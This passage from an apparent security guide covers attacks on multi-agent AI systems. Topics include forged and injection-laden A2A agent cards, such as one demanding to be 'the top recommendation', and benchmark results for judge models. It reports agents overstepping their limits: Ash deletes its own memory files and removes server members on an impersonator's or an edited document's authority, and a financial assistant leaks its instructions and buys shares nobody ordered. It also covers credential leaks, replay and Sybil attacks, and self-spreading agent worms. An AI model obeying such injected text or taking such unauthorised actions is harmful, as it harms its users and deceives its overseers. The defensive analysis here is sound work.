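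The firm should set different terms for different uses of the skill instead of a broad ban. It could allow customers to test the skill's accuracy, keep the verdicts and train their own staff with them, but forbid systematic testing to build a substitute for sale. The hardest case is a customer who rebuilds the skill only for internal use and then cancels the subscription. The firm loses that customer's fees but gains no competitor. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is theft or ordinary learning, so the firm should specify in the contract whether it is allowed. To enforce any of these terms, the firm will need records of which account submitted which invoices and when.

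## Choosing other agents: forged and misleading agent cards

When the firm hires an outside shipping agent, it can't see how that agent works. The firm's own agent may have to choose among several candidates, and its main evidence about each is an agent card written by the candidate's operator.

Google released the A2A protocol, which defines these cards, in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts the protocol. Version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, according to the foundation's developers' guide, *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

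### From finding a card to sending a job

Suppose an employee asks the research agent to arrange transport for a pallet of gearboxes. Under A2A, this takes five steps:

1. The agent finds a candidate's card. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows three routes: a fixed path on the provider's domain, a registry of agents, or a location that the customer has configured in advance.
2. The agent downloads the card over an encrypted connection.
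3. The software puts the card's free text into the model's context, including the descriptions of what the candidate can do.
4. The model compares this text with the job and chooses a candidate.
5. The software reads the chosen agent's address from the card and sends it the job, including the delivery address and the value of the goods.

An attacker can therefore influence the choice before the two agents exchange any messages. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that the whole sequence can run without human review.

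A version 1.0 card has 14 main fields, eight of them required: the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where it accepts jobs, the technical features it supports, its default input and output formats, and its skills. On a card, a skill is only a description of something the agent can do, not a package of instructions like a SKILL.md file. The optional fields are the provider, a link to documentation, an icon, signatures and two fields about authentication, so a card can be valid without naming the company that runs the agent.

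The authentication fields specify how the firm's agent must identify itself to the shipping agent, for example with an access token. They don't verify the shipping agent's identity. The certificate for the encrypted connection ties the shipping agent to a domain name, but an impostor can get a valid certificate for its own domain.

### Copied, altered and misleading cards

An attacker can copy the logistics company's public card, change the address that jobs are sent to, and publish the result on a similar-looking domain. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) lists task hijacking, data theft and impersonation among the risks. The firm can prevent this attack by confirming the domain with the logistics company, using contact details that did not come from the card.

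That check fails if the attacker breaks into the company's web server and alters the real card. The domain is still correct, so the card passes a check against any list of approved domains. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider this worse than a fake provider because it subverts the vetting the customer already did. A digital signature can reveal the alteration.

A signature doesn't help if the logistics company publishes a misleading card. The company might promise next-day delivery to places it doesn't serve, or include a sentence designed to make a model choose it. The domain and signature are both genuine, so the firm needs other evidence of whether the claims are true.

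Researchers have tested some of these attacks on working systems. A2ASecBench, a 2026 benchmark for A2A, covers six classes of attack, including card spoofing and "capability cloaking", both of which target the decision to admit an agent. It tests whether systems withstand the attacks but doesn't include a tool for checking cards in advance. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar (2026) in which manipulated cards redirected agents to an attacker's address.

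### What a signature on a card establishes

Before signing a card, the provider's software puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so the same card always produces the same bytes. It leaves out the signature field, since a signature can't cover itself. It then signs the bytes with a private key and attaches a header that identifies the key and may link to the matching public key.

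The customer's software verifies the signature in four steps:

1. It reads the key's identifier from the header.
2. It gets the public key, either from its own store of trusted keys or from the link.
3. It puts the card it received into the same standard form, again without the signature field.
4. It uses the public key to check the signature against the resulting bytes.

The value of this check depends on where the key comes from. Whoever signs the card also chooses the link in the header, so an impostor can sign a copied card with a new key, link to that key and pass verification. A link to the logistics company's own domain is safer, but an intruder on that server could replace both the card and the key, just as an intruder on a skill's download site could replace both the skill and its published hash. The firm should get the public key from the company when they agree the contract, and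 store it.

*Card signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes software that checks every card it takes in, including cards from a registry or a local cache and the extended cards that some agents show only to authenticated customers. One valid signature is enough, so a provider can sign with both an old and a new key while customers switch over. The firm checking the cards must therefore remove a stolen key from its key store, or cards signed by the thief will still pass.

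The specification makes signing optional and only recommends that customers verify a signature before they trust a card. An attacker could alter a signed card and delete the signature, and software that checks signatures only when they are present would accept the altered card. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) found integrity flaws in a related protocol, ACP, and traced them to its optional enforcement of signatures. The paper assessed A2A only from published literature, so the ACP finding suggests a risk in A2A's optional signing but doesn't demonstrate a flaw there. Once the firm knows that its shipping partner signs its cards, the firm's software should reject any unsigned card from that partner.

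As with a skill, a valid signature from the right key shows only who approved the card's text. In the second part of *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) therefore advises customers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

### What public cards contain

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for agent cards on 36.1 million registered domains from a March 2026 web index. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people independently labelled each card from its text alone and agreed on 300. After discussing the other ten, they classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious.

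The malicious card belonged to an agent called Einstein. It included ordinary marketing claims, along with the claim that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" when someone wants a cryptocurrency agent. This is closer to pushy advertising than to theft, but a model could treat it as an instruction and choose Einstein for no good reason.

The survey probably missed many agents. It covered registered domains, but companies often put services on subdomains, as in the specification's examples. It also could not cover private catalogues. If the researchers required every version 1.0 field, they would also have excluded cards in the older format. A benign label means only that the text looked harmless, because nobody tested whether the agents did what their cards claimed.

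Guirao Aguilera and colleagues used the survey and earlier research to define ten attacks in three groups. They then made ten altered versions of each of 60 benign cards, one for each attack. The last two columns show how often each attack was recognised by GPT-5.5, the best of nine language models overall, and by the model that did worst on that attack.

| Aim | Attack | What the card contains | GPT-5.5 | Worst model |
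|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate the choice | Indirect injection | Orders to the agent that reads it | 100% | 52% |
| Manipulate the choice | Ranking manipulation | Unsupported claims to be the best | 100% | 17% |
| Manipulate the choice | Evaluator manipulation | Requests for a favourable security verdict | 97% | 20% |
| Misrepresent abilities | Skill deception | A false account of what a skill does | 98% | 13% |
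| Misrepresent abilities | Skill chaining | Skills that are harmless alone but dangerous together | 98% | 25% |
| Misrepresent abilities | Out-of-context skills | Abilities that don't fit the agent's purpose, such as a freight agent that moves money | 95% | 18% |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Look-alike or invisible characters | 100% | 43% |
| Evade detection | Context pollution | Hostile text amid a mass of harmless text | 92% | 48% |
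| Evade detection | URL pivot | An address that leads somewhere unexpected | 93% | 53% |
| Evade detection | Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory details | 97% | 27% |

Some misleading agent cards resemble the broad descriptions that publishers use to get their skills loaded. A misleading card may do more harm than a broad skill description, because it can lead the firm to send a job and its data to a stranger.

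### How well a language model can judge a card

SECCARD, the checking system that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues propose, first checks that a card contains the required fields. Fixed rules then add points for warning signs such as superlatives, invisible characters and suspicious addresses. A score of 3 marks a card as suspicious, and a score of 8 marks it as malicious. A separate language model also reads the text and assigns its own label. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it can produce a wrong label but can't make it send data or hire anyone.

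The published results are for the judge alone. The table covers three tests, one on the 310 real cards, one on the 600 altered cards and their 60 unaltered originals, and one on another 260 hostile cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated. In the test on real cards, a suspicious or malicious card counts as "caught" if the judge gave it either label. In the other two tests, a malicious card counts as caught only if the judge labelled it malicious.

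| Judge | Real cards: caught | Real cards: false alarms | Altered cards: caught | Unaltered originals: false alarms | Generated cards: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
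| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

In the paper's main result, the best judge caught 97.0% of the altered cards and raised false alarms on 1.7% of the benign cards, which is one card out of 60. Those 60 came from a set of 282 benign cards. The same judge raised false alarms on 5.0% of the full set, so 5.0% is the better estimate of its false alarm rate.

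The best choice of judge also depends on the test. When judges only had to decide whether to hold a card for review, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 7 mistakes on the 310 real cards and GPT-5.5 made 17. But Gemini missed almost a third of the altered cards. Only one of the real cards was malicious, so they are better for measuring everyday false alarms than detection of deliberate attacks. On the generated cards, detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across the nine judges, although all had the same instructions. A firm that switches to a cheaper judge should therefore repeat the tests.

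None of the tests included an attacker who adapts. A real attacker could run a card through the same judge and revise it until it passed. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave attackers who change their cards over time to future research. They also didn't test whether an agent would have chosen the attacker's agent, only whether the judge recognised hostile text.

The judge also receives only selected fields and at most 6 KB of text, which was enough for more than 95% of the real cards. The firm should reject longer cards rather than shorten them for the judge, and should give its own agent only the fields the judge has read.

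### Evidence for a card's claims

A curated registry lists agents that its operator has checked. The A2A Project's *agent discovery* guide describes public marketplaces and catalogues for a company or team, but the protocol has no standard interface for them. Ghumare reports that this was still true in September 2026, so an organisation with many agents has to build or buy its own registry. Customers have to trust the operator's checks and its security. A registry that collects cards without checking them offers little protection, as the malicious skills in public skill registries show. A useful entry would record who checked the agent, what they checked, and which key the agent's provider uses.

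Outside parties can also vouch for an agent's individual claims. In *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), every skill or tool that an agent advertises comes with a signed credential. The skill's distributor or the tool's provider issues the credential for one particular agent, so another agent can't present it as its own. Before hiring the agent, a customer checks who issued the credential, whether it belongs to this agent, whether it is current, and whether the skill fits the agent's permissions. The agent's identity is also a credential, which covers its developer, code, operator and the setting it runs in.

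Zou and colleagues argue that an agent then can't advertise skills that it doesn't have. This holds only if issuers check that an agent has the skills before they sign and customers refuse agents without credentials. Even then, a credential from the distributor of a route-planning skill would show that the shipping agent has the skill but not that the pallets arrive on time. *InterSAGE* is a positioning paper that leaves performance tests and experience from real deployments to later publications.

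Trial tasks test performance directly. *Skillsets on the Chain* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents TrustAgentNet, a system that compares a skill's performance with its description before listing it. The system records the results in a ledger that approved organisations maintain together. In a test with 50 AI models, it accepted all 40 honest ones and stopped all ten with false claims. Ten is a small sample, and a system that misses a quarter of false claims would still stop all ten about 6% of the time. On 1,478 features of 171 skills from ClawHub, TrustAgentNet's accuracy was 84%.

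Passing a trial also doesn't guarantee that an agent will perform as well afterwards. An agent that mishandles 5% of shipments at random has a 36% chance of completing 20 trials without a problem. One that steals only valuable cargo would pass every trial that used cheap goods.

| Evidence | Whom the customer has to trust | State of use |
|---|---|---|
| Curated registry | The operator, to check agents properly and protect the list | Organisations build or buy their own; no standard interface |
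| InterSAGE credentials | The issuers, to check each claim before they sign | Published design |
| TrustAgentNet | The organisations that run the tests and the ledger | Hardware prototype |
| The firm's own trial shipments | The agent, to behave the same way after the trial | Possible now, without new infrastructure |

Some of the best evidence about a shipping agent comes from ordinary business checks. The firm can ask for the carrier's licence and proof of insurance, confirm both with the organisations that issued them, and call other customers. These checks show whether a real company will be answerable if a shipment disappears, which none of the technical methods shows.

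### Deciding whether to admit an agent

A strict procedure gives up much of what A2A offers, because agents can no longer hire strangers on their own. The firm can keep some of that freedom for price quotes. Its agent could send an unknown agent the route and weight of a shipment, without names or exact addresses, and treat the reply as untrusted text. Before sending a real job, the firm should do the following:

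1. Set the limits before reading any cards. An employee decides what the outside agent will do, what data it needs, and how much the firm could lose on one shipment.
2. Identify the company. An employee confirms its legal name, domain and public key through contact details obtained independently of the card. If the company doesn't sign its cards, the employee confirms the job address by phone and stores a hash of the approved card.
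3. Check the card with ordinary software. Reject it if a required field is missing, if the signature or stored hash doesn't match, or if the address for jobs is outside the confirmed domain.
4. Screen the text with fixed rules and a judge that has no tools. An employee reviews any card that either of them flags, and the firm rejects it unless there is a harmless explanation.
5. Check the claims that matter. For freight, these include the licence, the insurance and the places the company serves.
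6. Run a trial with several cheap shipments between the firm's own warehouses, which reveal no customer data. Compare the quotes, tracking reports and delivery times with what the card promised.
7. Add the agent to a list that the firm's agents can read but not edit, with its key, its approved address, a spending limit and an expiry date. When several approved agents could do a job, choose by price and past performance, not by the descriptions on their cards.
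8. Repeat the card checks whenever the card changes, and suspend new jobs until they are complete. A new job address or key also requires another call to the company, and a new skill stays unavailable until someone has approved it.

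## Verifying who is speaking and on whose authority

Once the firm has approved an outside agent, its software still has to establish that a given message comes from that agent. The same problem exists inside the firm. When the payment agent receives a message that invoice 1047 is due, apparently from the approval agent, three separate questions arise:

- Identity: did the approval agent send the message?
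- Authority: may the approval agent ask for this payment?
- Intent: does the request reflect what the people at the firm want?

A signature can show who sent a payment request, and a permission rule can show whether the sender is allowed to make it. A request based on a false memory entry passes both checks, even though nobody at the firm wants the payment. An agent is easy to exploit if it verifies only one of the sender's identity, the sender's authority and the facts behind the request, and assumes the other two.

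### A changed display name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which 20 researchers tried to break a group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, each with its own virtual machine, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

One researcher repeatedly asked Ash, an agent that used Kimi K2.5, for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Changing a display name doesn't change the Discord user ID, so Ash noticed that the name and ID didn't match and refused again.

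The researcher, still using the name "Chris", then opened a private channel with Ash. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there and accepted the impostor as its owner because of the name and tone. Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people, and the impostor was able to rename it and reassign administrative access. According to the paper's summary, Ash also complied with a shutdown request, but the detailed account shows only that it began preparing to shut down.

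Discord attaches the sender's ID to every message, so the ID that would have exposed the impostor was probably available in the private channel too. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions. This would help, but it still relies on the model to compare the two IDs. Ordinary code can compare them before the model reads the message, and will do so the same way in every channel.

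A single case like this shows that the attack is possible and that Ash didn't reliably check who its owner was, but not how often the attack works or whether the agents that used Claude would have made the same mistake. It also doesn't isolate the cause, because the new channel removed both the conversation history and Ash's earlier suspicions. The damage also depended on the set-up, since the agents could run any command and edit their own instructions. Some other attacks in the trial failed, including a manipulation attempt that the agents recognised. The firm can learn more by repeating the test on its own agents, in new and old channels, with each model it uses.

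### Authority claimed in the text

An attacker doesn't need to impersonate anyone if the agent accepts a document as a source of authority. In another case that Shapira and colleagues report, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to it in memory, but the researcher could still edit the document, and later added a list of banned members and "holidays" with special rules. When the researcher asked Ash to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including members of the research team. Ash also shared the link with other agents without being asked.

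Ash identified the researcher correctly but treated a document as if it could grant rights that its author didn't have. Similarly, someone might email the firm's intake agent that the finance director has approved a payment. The firm's software should treat that statement as a claim to check, and the actual approval should arrive through a system that the email's author can't write to.

### Instructions slipped into a session

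In October 2025, Unit 42 described an attack it calls agent session smuggling. One agent sends a normal request to another agent that an attacker controls. Before returning the answer, the attacker's agent sends extra messages in the same session. Because both agents keep track of the conversation, these messages look like part of the task.

Unit 42 demonstrated the attack with a financial assistant that asked a hostile research assistant for news about the AI market. The research assistant first asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and in answering them the financial assistant disclosed its system instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In a second demonstration, the research assistant's extra messages led the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had not ordered. Both times the research assistant also delivered the news, which is all the user would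 have seen in an ordinary chat window.

Checking the research assistant's identity would not have helped, because it was the agent the financial assistant had meant to contact. The research assistant had authority to supply news but not to order a purchase. Unit 42 says the attack doesn't depend on a flaw in A2A and could affect any system in which agents remember a conversation. The risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents.

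The evidence is two demonstrations by a company that sells protection against such attacks. Unit 42 reports no success rate and had not seen the attack in real use. Its main recommendation is still sound. A person should confirm sensitive actions in a part of the application that the model can't influence, such as a push notification. Unit 42 also suggests comparing each incoming instruction with the original task and ending the session if they diverge. That comparison seems more likely to catch an instruction to buy shares than a plausible question about the user's needs, but Unit 42 gives no test results for it.

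The firm can reduce the risk further by giving each session only the permissions its task requires. If the shipping agent asks for a customs fee during a freight booking, the firm's agent should be unable to pay it from that session.

### Many agents with one controller

Creating a new cryptographic key takes almost no effort, so one attacker can run many agents, each with a valid identity. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Microsoft researcher John Douceur showed in 2002 that such attacks are almost always possible unless a trusted party vouches for identities.

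Suppose the firm asks five agents, chosen at random from an open registry, for their opinions on a new supplier. The registry lists 20 honest agents and 30 fake ones that an attacker added. The attacker then has a 69% chance of controlling at least three of the five answers. Signatures on the answers don't change this, since each fake agent signs with its own key.

The firm should therefore count accountable companies instead of agents. If it confirms the legal identity behind each agent and accepts one answer per company, the attacker needs three companies to get a majority. An attacker can still pass this check with shell companies, which the TamperedChef campaign used to get software certificates, but they cost more than keys. For a decision as important as a payment, the firm shouldn't rely on a vote at all.

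### Credentials that leak

An impostor with a stolen credential can present exactly what the real agent would. The April 2026 study *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* shows that skills can expose these credentials. The researchers sampled 17,022 skills from a large marketplace, searched them for signs of credential handling, and ran 3,156 candidates with fake keys and passwords. Each fake carried a marker so they could trace a leak to a particular skill. After manual review, they confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, and judged 437 of these careless and 83 malicious.

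The most common mistake was leaving debugging output in a script, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the carelessly written skills. A developer prints an access token while testing and forgets to remove the line. The program around an agent adds printed output to the model's context, so anyone who can talk to the agent may be able to get the token by asking for it. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and the refresh token that can obtain new ones.

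The 89.6% figure is a share of skills (466 of 520), although the abstract describes it as the share of leaked credentials that are immediately exploitable. The paper also describes the leaks as happening during normal execution. That apparently includes ordinary tasks that involve a hostile web page, since the paper puts 237 of the 520 skills in a group that leaked mainly when they processed hostile content.

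Deleting a leaked key from a skill does not remove it from other copies of the skill's repository. The study found 107 skills with credentials written into their files, and developers fixed 91.6% of these cases after the researchers reported them. But the same secrets remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories. Only the service that issued a key can make every copy of that key useless, by cancelling it.

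### One payment request, step by step

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose a set of practices for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. They treat an agent as another program that needs an identity and permissions, and reuse existing standards where possible. The following design applies that approach to a payment of 4,200 euros for invoice 1047:

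1. **Identify each agent.** When the approval agent starts, the firm's identity service checks which program is running and where. It then issues a credential that lasts 15 minutes and works only with a private key held by the agent's software. The payment agent gets a different credential.
2. **Record what a person authorised.** A finance clerk logs in and starts the day's payment run. The firm's authorisation server issues the approval agent a delegation token, a signed statement of what it may do for the clerk. This one covers due invoices from approved suppliers, up to 5,000 euros each and 20,000 euros in total, until the end of the day.
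3. **Narrow the authority.** The approval agent finds that invoice 1047 is due and exchanges its token for a smaller one. The new token lets only the payment agent pay 4,200 euros for invoice 1047, once, within five minutes.
4. **Sign the request.** The approval agent's software signs a message that contains the sender, the recipient, the payment details, a hash of the new token, the time and a random number that it has never used before.
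5. **Check the request outside the model.** The payment agent's model reads the request and proposes a payment. A separate payment service verifies the credentials, the signature, the token and the random number. It confirms that the invoice matches an order and a delivery, takes the account number from the supplier register, and pays only if its records show no earlier payment.

Kasselman and colleagues strictly require that the model never have access to credentials, because a prompt injection could lead it to disclose or misuse them. They also reject static API keys, the long-lived codes that many services accept in place of a login. These keys work for anyone who has a copy, don't identify the agent, and are hard to replace.

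A token that works for whoever holds it has a similar weakness, because a thief can use it until it expires. The firm's tokens should therefore work only for a program that also proves it has the matching private key. A thief who copies a token from a log can't use it without the key. The IETF charter for OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, already lists this check, called proof of possession, among its features, along with token exchange and revocation.

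Signing the message also lets the payment service verify the original sender when an encrypted connection can't. Companies often place gateways between programs, and a gateway may end one encrypted connection and start another. The payment service can then verify from the connection only that the message came from the gateway, but the original sender's signature stays with the message all the way.

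But a signature remains valid on a copy, so an attacker can record a genuine message and send it again. Louck and colleagues list this replay attack among the main threats to communication between agents. The random number lets the payment service recognise the copy, and the five-minute limit means that the service doesn't have to store old numbers indefinitely. The number can't stop the approval agent from writing a second request for the same invoice with a new number, so the service also needs its own record of payments. If a connection fails and the agent repeats the request, the service can use that record to return the result of the first payment instead of paying twice.

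Narrowing each token does not limit the total amount the agent can authorise. The approval agent could create 20 tokens for 5,000 euros each, all within the limit for a single invoice, and authorise 100,000 euros in total. The authorisation server therefore has to keep a running total and refuse any token that would take the day's payments above 20,000 euros.

| Attack | What stops it |
|---|---|
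| A stranger uses the approval agent's name | The signature, because the stranger doesn't have the agent's key |
| Someone changes the amount on the way | The signature, because it no longer matches the message |
| Someone resends a genuine request | The single-use number, or the time limit if the copy arrives late |
| An email claims that the finance director has approved a payment | The delegation token, because the email can't supply one |
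| The payment agent tries to pay a different invoice | The limits in the token |
| The shipping agent asks for money during a freight booking | The absence of a payment token in that session |
| A thief copies a token from a log | The private key that has to accompany it |
| A false memory entry leads the approval agent to request a payment to the wrong account | The supplier register, which the payment service reads instead of the request |
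| A hijacked approval agent requests payment of a false invoice | Only the comparison with orders and deliveries |

The last two rows depend on business records rather than identity. If a firm installed every signature and token in this design but let the model supply the account number, it would still pay the criminals behind the false bank notice.

### Certificates tied to a model and its tools

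An ordinary certificate identifies an agent by its key. The certificate stays valid if someone replaces the agent's model or adds a tool, even though the agent can now do things nobody considered when approving it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an agent certified to write and test code that later acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace.

The capability-bound certificate that Zhou proposed in March 2026 names the model's provider and version. It also contains a hash of the complete list of tools, including their versions, code and permissions. Before granting access, a verifier does four things:

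1. It checks the chain of signatures back to a trusted person or organisation.
2. It hashes the agent's current list of tools and compares the result with the certificate.
3. It checks that the requested access is within the agent's limits.
4. It confirms that nobody has revoked the certificate.

A new tool changes the hash, so the agent loses access until someone authorises it again. New memories and user preferences don't affect the hash, so ordinary conversations leave the certificate valid. An agent can issue certificates to helpers, but a helper's limits can't exceed its parent's, and the number of further delegations allowed has to fall at every step. As defined, the rule compares each helper only with its parent, so ten helpers could each have the parent's full allowance of requests. The firm would again need a shared limit on their combined requests.

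Zhou measured the cost on a computer with an Apple M2 processor.

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Verify a chain of certificates | 0.097 ms |
| Hash a list of ten tools | 0.005 ms |
| Add a signed record to the log | 0.448 ms |
| All checks and records for one tool call | About 0.62 ms |
| Verify a certificate that hides some of its contents | 13.8 ms |

The added delay is small compared with a typical tool call, which takes 50 to 500 ms. In a test with five agents and real calls to Claude, the checks took about 10 ms of a run of about a minute. The slower method in the last row lets an agent prove that it has a permission without revealing all its tools, which could matter between competitors.

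The system detected all seven attacks Zhou staged in this test, while OAuth and ordinary activity logs detected none. The comparison favours the new system because the attacks came from a list of threats it was designed to address. The system raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, though this is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 3.3%.

Running the checks takes little effort, but keeping the certificates current may take more. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates needs about 520 certificate operations a year. A computer can do these in a fraction of a second, but a person who reviewed each update would have ten to read every week. Zhou suggests accepting a range of versions and renewing certificates automatically, which saves work but gives up some of the protection of pinning exact versions.

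For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the provider can change the code without changing the hash. For a tool that runs arbitrary code, the certificate shows that the agent has the tool but not what the agent will do with it. The verifier also needs an accurate list of the agent's current tools. If the agent's own software supplies that list, an attacker who controls the software could submit the approved list instead of the current one.

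Zhou proposes detecting a secretly replaced model by repeating some of its work with the declared model and comparing the two outputs. This is difficult because many models don't give the same answer twice. With settings meant to minimise variation, the average match between repeated answers ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, where 1 is a perfect match. The test with five agents used a threshold of 0.85. Claude Sonnet 4, the model named in the tested agent's certificate, averaged only 0.823 against itself, so the threshold could flag many answers that did come from the declared model.

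The certificates don't prevent prompt injection either. An investigator can use Zhou's log to help find where hostile text entered a chain of agents, but only after the attack.

### Where the standards stand

By late 2026, the firm could buy products based on established identity standards, but no finished standard for agents covered the whole payment example.

In the United States, NIST published a draft concept paper in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) asked companies how they identify agents, control their access, keep records that a party can't later deny, and limit prompt injection. The paper is part of a wider programme on agents that started on 17 February, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Comments closed on 2 April. The announcement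 of a November talk by Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors, mentions more than 600 formal responses (*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). A concept paper sets no requirements, so a vendor can't meaningfully claim to comply with it.

The IETF's work is more specific. The March version of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues proposed "a model" for agent identity, and the July version proposed "best practices". The IETF's working group on identity for software workloads (WIMSE) adopted the draft, and a new draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, has replaced it. The work therefore continues, although the IETF's status page now lists the original draft as expired and archived. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text. The IETF has not approved it as a standard, and the details can still change.

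The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a common login standard built on OAuth. It also published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by South and colleagues that Zhou cites. Zhou also cites "OpenID Connect for Agents", which is one author's proposed extension. Its name doesn't mean the foundation has adopted it. The IETF draft also draws on the foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets one organisation notify another of security events such as a revoked session.

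A2A is the only one of these efforts with a finished specification for agents, but it leaves run-time authentication to existing web standards. One provider's agent card may specify a short-lived token tied to a key, while another's specifies a static API key, and both can comply with A2A. The firm should therefore ask the logistics company whether each agent has its own identity, how long credentials last, whether a stolen token works without its key, and how quickly the company can cancel a token.

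### When the real agent has been hijacked

Suppose an attacker takes control of the approval agent through a hostile email. The agent's requests still pass every identity check, even with a capability-bound certificate, because the agent still runs the approved model and uses the approved tools. A short-lived credential doesn't help by itself, because the identity service renews it every 15 minutes as long as the same program is running in the same place.

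Identity controls are useful even against hijacking, the most likely attack on an agent. Without them, an attacker wouldn't need to hijack anything, because any program that could reach the payment agent could give it orders. The controls also limit a hijacking in three ways.

Signatures make it possible to attribute actions to a particular agent. Here they show that the false requests came from the approval agent, and an investigator can trace those requests to the hostile email if a log links each one to what the agent had read. If the four agents shared one login, the firm would know only that one of them was responsible. With an outside partner, both sides should sign the record of each exchange so that neither can alter it in a later dispute. Signatures can't show whether a message resulted from an attack, an honest error or a person's instruction.

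They also limit the agent's authority. A hijacked agent with no total limit could send 300,000 euros in an hour by making one 5,000-euro payment a minute. The clerk's token caps the day's loss at 20,000 euros, and the checks against orders and the supplier register may stop some of that. The firm could lower the cap, but more legitimate invoices would then have to wait for a person.

Finally, separate identities let the firm revoke one agent's access while the others continue to work. To do this, the firm has to stop the identity service from renewing the agent's credential and have the payment service refuse the current one, which the agent could otherwise keep using for up to 15 minutes. The firm also has to cancel any tokens the agent has already passed on. Otherwise the payment agent, whose own credential is still valid, would carry out the requests it has received.

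None of this shows whether the people at the firm want a particular payment. For large or unusual amounts, the payment service should ask an employee directly, on a screen that shows the supplier, amount and account number from the service's own records. If the hijacked agent wrote the explanation on that screen, the employee would be relying on the attacker's description of the payment.

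## Containing a compromise and cleaning up after it

Poisoned memory, harmful skills and false identities are more dangerous in combination, because one attack can supply what another needs. When a stranger's email puts a lie into the firm's memory, an accurate provenance label shows that the claim came from outside. But if a harmful skill has already leaked an agent's credential, the attacker can enter the same lie under that agent's name, and the label will wrongly show the agent as the source.

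### From a harmful skill to a false payment

Suppose the firm runs all four agents on one computer and installs a free invoice-reading skill. The skill reads invoices, but it also finds the approval agent's credential for the shared memory in a settings file and sends it to an attacker. The attacker connects as the approval agent and writes that finance has confirmed a supplier's new account number by phone. A week later, the payment agent retrieves this entry and prepares a transfer to the attacker's account.

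| Step in the attack | What would stop it there |
|---|---|
| The firm installs the skill | An examination or test that reveals the hidden behaviour before anyone signs the package |
| The skill reads the credential | A sandbox that contains only the scanned invoice |
| The skill sends the credential out | A network rule that blocks every connection from the skill |
| The attacker connects to the memory | A credential that works only with a private key stored out of the skill's reach |
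| The attacker writes the entry | A rule that only the finance system, and no agent, can mark an account number as confirmed |
| The payment agent acts on the entry | A payment service that takes account numbers only from the supplier register |

If each of these six defences failed independently 20% of the time, the attack would get through about once in 15,600 attempts. But some may fail together. If the invoice reader runs with the full rights of the computer's user, it may be able to read the credential, copy the private key and switch off the network rule. If one wrong setting disables those three defences, and the firm gets it wrong 20% of the time, the attack gets through about once in 625 attempts.

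The supplier register is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on the agents' computer.

### Attacks that spread by themselves

The attacker carries out most of the steps in the example, but in a self-spreading attack the agents pass the hostile text on without further help. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) is a study of such attacks.

Hostile text spreads through files that an agent can write and that its software later loads into the model's context, such as long-term memory, daily notes, cached summaries and lists of scheduled tasks. Many agents start up at regular intervals to check a task list. If the list contains hostile text, the agent reads it at the next check, even if the attacker has sent nothing since. The agent may then repeat the text in a shared chat channel, where another agent reads it and saves it to its own files.

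Zha and Wang tested three open-source agent platforms, which they did not name because the developers were still working on fixes. They found 31 files that could carry an attack. In each test, they sent one message from an account without special rights and did not intervene further. The attack passed through a chain of three agents on every platform, and through another chain that crossed between platforms. In a separate test, an agent with few permissions passed the text to one that could run commands, which carried out the attacker's instructions.

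These tests show that such attacks can work, but are a poor guide to how often current agents would fall for them. Zha and Wang report 100% compliance from two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't state how many trials this figure represents. All the agents belonged to the researchers.

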